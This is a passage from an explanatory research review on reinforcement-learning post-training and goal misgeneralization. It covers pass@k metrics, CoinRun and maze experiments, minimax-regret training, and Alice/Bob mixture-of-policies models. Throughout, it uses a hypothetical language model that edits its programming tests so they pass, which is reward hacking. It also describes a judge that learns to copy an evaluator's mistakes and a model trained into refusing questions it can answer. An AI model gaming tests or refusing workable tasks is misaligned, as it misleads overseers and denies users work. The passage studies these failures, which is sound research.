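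Once a model can combine a few steps, RL often teaches it to combine more. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on pairs of mathematics problems in which the second requires the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion parameters trained this way reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after RL on single problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, accuracy was 78%, compared with 58%. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the model combines given numbers into an expression with a target value. RL helped with longer lists of numbers and with expression structures that had not occurred in training, but some structures stayed difficult.

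The gains are less reliable when the skills have little in common. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on two separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but it did not reliably improve accuracy on problems that needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that required a new kind of strategy.

### Lucky answers

Pass@k for large k can also overstate what a base model can do. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A language model can also reach the right number despite a mistake in its reasoning.

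Wen and colleagues therefore propose *CoT-Pass@K*, which counts a response only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning written before the answer, are correct. They used a smaller language model to judge the reasoning and checked some of its verdicts by hand. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned with RL stayed ahead of its base model on this measure at every K tested, up to 1,024, although the base model caught up under ordinary pass@K.

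They also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Suppose correct reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α, and flawed reasoning with a lower probability β. If a share p of the responses use correct reasoning, their average GRPO advantage is (1 − p)(α − β)/σ, and the average for the rest is −p(α − β)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With p = 10%, α = 90% and β = 10%, the averages are about 1.9 and −0.2, so training makes correct reasoning more common. This holds only if the model already samples some correct reasoning, so the argument is compatible with the view that RL mainly makes existing solutions more frequent.

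Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky answers by reading the reasoning behind the correct answers to problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time. On a school mathematics test, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one properly reasoned solution. On AIME 2024, 5 of 6 did, excluding one unclear case. Guessing is also unlikely to explain their programming results, since a program must pass a whole set of tests. But Wen and colleagues cite another team that found its RL-trained model kept an advantage on a newer set of programming problems, with pass@K gains for K up to 1,024.

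Yue and colleagues read the reasoning themselves, while the other side used an automatic judge. The readings are probably more reliable case by case but cover few problems. An automatic judge can cover far more, but its mistakes could favour either model. Over 1,024 attempts, a judge that occasionally accepts flawed reasoning would inflate the base model's score. A judge that rejects short but valid reasoning might favour the fine-tuned model if its explanations are fuller.

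*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes *Cover@τ*, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weights k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹. For k = 256, about 92% of the weight is on values of τ below 1%, so Pass@256 depends almost entirely on whether a model can solve problems at all, however rarely. This makes it useful for judging what RL might reinforce, but much less useful for predicting how a model will perform in use.

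### Reaching new responses step by step

Many of these results are compatible if RL can teach a model to produce new responses by training it on easier ones that it already samples. Suppose a model performs each operation correctly 30% of the time when it has to combine several. It solves two-step problems 9% of the time, which is frequent enough to train on, but eight-step problems only once in about 15,000 attempts. If training on two-step problems raises its accuracy to 90% per operation, and this carries over to longer problems, it will solve eight-step problems 43% of the time. It will then produce responses that it almost never produced before, without having sampled any of them in training.

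This would explain why Yuan and colleagues see progress on new combinations while Yue and colleagues find few newly solved problems on standard benchmarks. Training for those benchmarks may not include suitable easier steps. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* similarly attributes RL's success on unfamiliar tasks to new combinations of familiar steps. Process rewards can supply the missing intermediate successes within a single problem, and a teacher's solutions can supply them from outside.

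From this idea, Qu predicts that if a model already samples full solutions, RL should mostly make them more frequent. If it has the separate skills but doesn't sample full solutions, it probably needs examples of combinations, easier problems or intermediate rewards. If it lacks the skills as well, it needs to learn those too. In Qu's own experiments, however, performance on the separate skills was a poor predictor of whether a model would improve. Two models with perfect scores on F and G learned nothing, while all three models that had seen 300 combinations improved despite almost always failing at G on its own. Improvement depended on whether the model sampled any full solutions, and Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't yet show that measuring separate skills improves the prediction.

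### Correct answers and goal-separating states

All these experiments count correct answers to problems that the researchers chose. In the earlier example of a model that can edit its programming tests, a benchmark that checks only whether the tests pass gives full marks for both edited tests and correct programs. If the benchmark protects its tests, the model can't choose between editing them and writing a correct program. Neither score shows whether the model could edit tests during training, or what reward it got for doing so.

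Yue and colleagues also drew 256 responses per problem to evaluate a model that had trained on 8 per prompt at a time, so a response that appears in the evaluation may never have occurred in training. To find out whether training could have distinguished two goals, researchers would have to search the training rollouts for states in which the goals require different behaviour.

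## What a policy learns to pursue when separating states are rare or absent

Researchers have tested what a trained agent does when it enters a state that separates two goals. The best-known test uses CoinRun, the video game that the corridor imitates. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points, the only points available, and ends the episode. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes experiments in which the agent trained with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The levels varied widely in layout and difficulty, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

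When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Even an agent that couldn't see the coin would sometimes bump into it, so the researchers also estimated how often such an agent would miss it. The trained agent missed the coin less often, so it may also have learned a weak preference for coins.

When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent missed the coin far less often, and raising that percentage reduced misses further. In a training set of 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000.

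Without such levels, the agent learned to act in a way that fit a goal of moving right, but its predictions of future reward, which PPO uses to estimate advantages, fit a goal of reaching the end wall. The predictions were highest next to the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. In training, both goals had called for the same behaviour as getting the coin.

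### When ignoring the intended goal costs almost nothing

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calculates how rare the levels that separate two goals can be before training may accept a policy that pursues the wrong one. It compares a true goal with a *proxy goal*, which calls for nearly the same behaviour in training but not everywhere. In a *non-distinguishing* level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true one, so training there never discourages an agent from pursuing the proxy. A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return by more than C. The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and β in later use.

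Their first theorem assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training may end with any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If α is at most ε, then in later use at least one of these policies pursues the proxy goal perfectly and loses more than βC of the true return.

Suppose α is 1% and ε is 2%. A policy that always pursues the proxy gets the best possible return in 99% of the training levels. In the other 1%, it loses at most 1 point per level, because returns lie between 0 and 1. Its average return is therefore at most 0.01 below the best, so it may pass training that tolerates an error of 0.02. If every level after training is distinguishing and C is 0.5, the same policy loses more than half a point per level.

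The condition α ≤ ε is sufficient for this, but not always necessary. If a few training episodes in the corridor without its pressure plate start with the coin in cell 1, the best policy earns three points in each and the move-right policy earns none. This is a loss of 0.6 per episode when rewards are scaled so that the maximum of five points equals 1. The move-right policy therefore stays within the tolerance of 0.02 until these episodes make up 3.3% of training.

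The theorem establishes only a possibility. The same tolerance allows a policy that goes for the coin everywhere, and the proof doesn't show which of the two a neural network is more likely to learn. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that their model leaves out inductive bias. The tolerance ε is also an abstraction, because developers usually don't know how far a trained policy is from the best one.

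### How many distinguishing levels standard training needed

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained agents in three kinds of maze. Each agent controls a mouse and is rewarded for reaching cheese or for opening chests, each of which takes one key. Standard training draws new levels at random from a fixed mixture. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in that mixture from 0.001% to 10%, and included 0% and 100% for comparison.

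| Maze | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share that standard training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

With smaller shares, the agents still did well in the usual levels. In the distinguishing levels, they went to the corner or the dish, or collected more keys than they could use. They could still find their way through a maze, so the failure was in their goals.

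The published settings imply that a run in the cheese mazes used about 1.6 million levels, so the 1% that could have corrected the agent came to about 16,000. The agent in the corner maze trained on all 16,000 and still tended to head for the corner. In principle, one such level is enough to show that the reward comes from the cheese, but a policy-gradient update averages over the whole batch, and levels that make up 1% of the training data have little influence on that average.

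Good coverage therefore doesn't ensure that standard training will use it. In the original corridor, Jin and colleagues' planner can work even when a move is tried only once in 192 episodes, or about 0.5%, because it looks up what happened in each state separately. Deep RL needed shares about 20 times as large in the two harder mazes, although mazes and corridors differ too much for an exact comparison.

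More training helped a little. In the dish maze, when 0.1% of the training levels were distinguishing, the agent gradually stopped going for the dish after 200 million steps. This fits the theorem, since longer training should reduce ε. When the share of distinguishing levels was even smaller, standard training did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the alternative methods did after 200 million.

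The required share of distinguishing levels depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn, as well as on the rewards. In the main experiments, the dish's position appeared in six layers of the input grid and the cheese's in only one, which made the dish easier to learn about. When both appeared in one layer, standard training became fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels.

### Training where the agent falls furthest short

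An average can hide a complete failure in a rare level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested training methods based on *regret*, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return that the policy gets there:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is the level, V is the expected return, and the maximum is over all policies π′. *Minimax-regret* training is meant to minimize a policy's largest regret over all available levels. An adversary, in practice another program, keeps choosing levels where the current policy's regret is high, and the agent trains on those.

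In the earlier example, the policy that ignores the true goal has an average regret of at most 0.01, but a regret of more than 0.5 in each distinguishing level. The adversary would choose those levels. Since the policy can observe which level it is in, a single policy can in principle achieve zero regret in every level. Any policy within ε of the minimax optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level, and hence under any mixture of the available levels, whatever the share of distinguishing levels in the original training set.

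Choosing the levels with the lowest scores would not work, because some mazes have no route to the cheese. In the corner maze, this method usually filled about 80% of the adversary's collection with unsolvable levels, compared with 18% among ordinary levels. The agents didn't learn to do well even in ordinary levels. An unsolvable level has zero regret, since no policy could do better there.

The experiments tested two practical approximations, prioritized level replay and ACCEL. Prioritized level replay samples levels from the training distribution, keeps those with the highest estimated regret, and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL also makes small random edits to the levels it keeps. In the corner maze, both methods avoided goal misgeneralization with 1% distinguishing levels, while standard training needed 10%. ACCEL did best when it could calculate regret exactly. It was then very robust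 in all three mazes at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%. At that rate, a run in the cheese mazes would sample only about 16 distinguishing levels, but ACCEL can keep them and make many similar ones.

Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible return in each level. For the mazes, a solver program provided this, but such a program is rarely available elsewhere. The other estimate replaces the best possible return with the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. This worked badly with keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than standard training. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely gets a high return there by chance. The estimate is then too low, and the adversary passes over the levels the agent most needs. The same problem would arise with a language model that never samples a good response to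 a prompt, because its estimated regret on that prompt would be zero.

When training contains no distinguishing levels (α = 0), replay has none to select. The standard version of ACCEL also failed, because its edits moved walls and starting positions but left the cheese in its corner. When edits could move the cheese, or change the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even at α = 0. The guarantee covers only the levels that the adversary can produce, so someone still has to give it a way to vary the feature that distinguishes the goals.

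### When the reward is wrong in the separating states

Minimax-regret training also assumes that the reward correctly favours the true goal in distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. The assumption is safe when the task is to find cheese in a maze, but less so for the model that can edit its programming tests. If the reward depends only on passing the tests, training on more rollouts with edited tests would teach the model to edit them.

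In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem for systems that answer questions. They call a training environment *ambiguous* between two goals if both have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. This is stricter than the conditions in the first theorem, which allow a few distinguishing levels and policies that are only nearly optimal. Their result applies when the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and one that leads to very different behaviour outside training. They prove that if the training method may produce any agent that is optimal in training, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal outside training. This result also concerns only what can happen, and its main premise, that the method may produce any optimal agent, does not account for any tendency of neural networks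 to learn some optimal policies over others.

In one example from Friedl and colleagues, an AI learns to judge whether programs are correct, using labels from a human engineer. If every label in training is right, judging correctness and predicting the engineer's label earn the same reward. The two goals lead to different answers on programs with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. If training includes such programs, the engineer mislabels them, and predicting the engineer's label earns more reward. Friedl and colleagues prove that when the evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn, every agent capable enough to be optimal under all conditions will reproduce the evaluator's judgments, including the mistakes.

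More coverage would make the problem worse in this case. Training needs programs that the engineer misjudges, with correct labels from another source. A developer might get such labels by planting faults in programs, provided that the network treats planted faults like natural ones.

### Preferences among objects that never appeared together

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what agents pursue when training contains no separating states. Their agents learned to find an object in a small maze. There were 12 possible objects, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. They trained 12 agents on one object each, and another 96 on one object and then a second. Each maze contained only the current goal, so an agent trained to find a red cross earned the same reward whether it pursued red objects, crosses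 or any object.

Brown and Young then put two objects in the maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested each agent on 276 pairs, with 100 episodes per pair. The objects included a colour and two shapes that no agent had seen in training. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, they gave every object a score, much like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores predicts which object the agent will choose. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the rest.

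Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did, so an agent trained on a red cross was more likely to pursue other crosses than other red objects. Values from the first stage of training also persisted through the second, even for features the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and the second goal's new feature gained less value than it would have otherwise.

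Brown and Young explain these effects with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Each stage of training raises the values of the goal's features until their sum reaches a fixed target. Suppose the target is 1 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross raises red and cross to 0.5 each. If the second goal is a black cross, it already has a value of 0.5 from cross, so black and cross gain only 0.25 each. The agent ends with 0.75 for cross, 0.5 for red and 0.25 for black. It then prefers a red ring to a black ring, although its most recent training rewarded only a black object.

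In the full model, some features can be easier to learn than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. The model has 57 parameters, which are the same for all agents. To test it, Brown and Young trained more agents, bringing the total to 298. Some of the new agents had a second, unrewarded object in the maze. A version of the model fitted only to agents trained in one stage also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that left out the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the variation. All the agents used the same type of network and algorithm, and each training run used a single random seed.

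### Training that selects among a language model's policies

A language model already has many ways of behaving before RL fine-tuning, which may mainly change how often it uses each one. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built models in which this has drastic effects. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter version of the open model Gemma 3 to respond to multiple-choice questions in two ways. Each question was labelled A or B. As "Alice", the model answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B. As "Bob", it did the reverse. Every response began with one of the names, and after this fine-tuning the model chose each name about half the time.

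Barzdukas and colleagues then applied RL to questions labelled A, with a reward only for correct answers. The model learned to answer almost every question as Alice, the name that earned rewards, whichever label the question had. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B, even though both sets contained the same questions. The original Gemma model scored 65%, close to the 63% after RL, so the model could still answer the questions. RL on label B had the opposite effect.

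The researchers also analyse a mixture of fixed policies in which policy i has weight wᵢ and average training reward rᵢ, and gradient ascent changes only the weights. Policies with less than the best reward eventually disappear. If several policies share the best reward, the more common one gains on the others. For two such policies i and j, the logarithm of wᵢ/wⱼ grows at the rate

(wᵢ − wⱼ)(r* − r̄)

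where r* is the best reward and r̄ is the current average. Suppose one policy never edits programming tests and another edits them whenever it can. If the tests are protected throughout training, both may earn the full reward. The reward then favours neither policy, but if the second starts with 30% of the weight and the first with 20%, training increases the second one's lead until the average reward reaches its maximum.

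Barzdukas and colleagues extended the idea to more complicated cases. In one, with six kinds of task, RL on any three led their model to refuse the other three. In another, questions carried dates between 2024 and 2027. RL on questions from 2025 left performance poor on those from 2026 and 2027, and further RL on questions from 2026 did not help with those from 2027. Adding newly discovered situations to training one at a time may therefore fix only those situations.

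The researchers deliberately built these failures into the models, and they do not expect natural failures to look much like them. The experiments show that RL can reward a model for correct behaviour on one set of prompts while making it useless on another, but they don't measure how often this happens by accident. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, training on mathematics prompts with random rewards did relatively little damage to behaviour on other kinds of prompt. In the Alice and Bob model, one early choice controls the behaviour on both labels, so the effect of training on one label carries over completely to the other. How closely ordinary models resemble either case probably depends on how much their behaviour on different prompts has in common.

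### How far generalisation can replace coverage

Neural networks are useful because they handle situations that were not in their training data. One could therefore argue that a network may learn the intended goal with few or no separating states, and that the huge numbers in coverage theory are irrelevant.

The CoinRun result supports much of this argument. Two thousand levels with random coins include only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of layout and coin position, yet the agent learned to go for the coin in unseen levels. It needed examples with the coin away from the end of the level, but it did not need to visit every state. The theory of linear features implies the same, because a moderate number of visits to a coin away from the wall can determine the coin's value everywhere. ACCEL's success with so few distinguishing levels is further evidence that a few such levels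 can be enough if training gives them enough weight.

The researchers put coins in random places because they already suspected that the agent would confuse the coin with the end of the level, but developers often won't know which confusion to expect. The 2% figure is also specific to one game and one network. In the corner maze, which poses nearly the same problem, 1% was too little for standard training and about 10% was enough.

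The wrong kind of variation in training may replace one proxy with another. In a maze experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the cheese appeared at random within a region around the upper-right corner. Enlarging the region made the agent better at finding cheese elsewhere, but the agent continued to rely on location until the region was quite large. Varying the cheese's position within a small region shows that the reward is not for reaching the exact corner. But an agent that searches only that region still earns the reward in every training level, so the variation does not distinguish this behavior from searching the whole maze.

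When separating states are absent, the argument depends entirely on the network's inductive bias, and the study by Brown and Young partly supports it. Their agents generalised consistently, and a fairly simple model could predict how from their training history. If this held for larger systems, developers could foresee some unintended goals without covering every state. But agents can generalise consistently without having learned what the designer wanted. For example, a designer who used a red cross to teach an agent to collect red objects would probably get an agent that collects crosses.

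It can also be hard to predict which feature a network will prefer. In another experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an agent trained to find a yellow diagonal line was then given a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem about 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape, the opposite of what Brown and Young usually found. The results don't contradict each other, because the images and training differed, but a rule learned from one environment would have given the wrong prediction in the other.

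Language models may have an advantage that these agents lacked. They start with much knowledge about what people want, and a prompt can describe the task in words. A model that can already distinguish writing a correct program from editing the tests might pursue the first even if training never separates them. Agents that learn from scratch in a maze provide little evidence about whether this happens. The ability to distinguish the two is not sufficient, though, since the Alice and Bob model refused questions it could have answered correctly.
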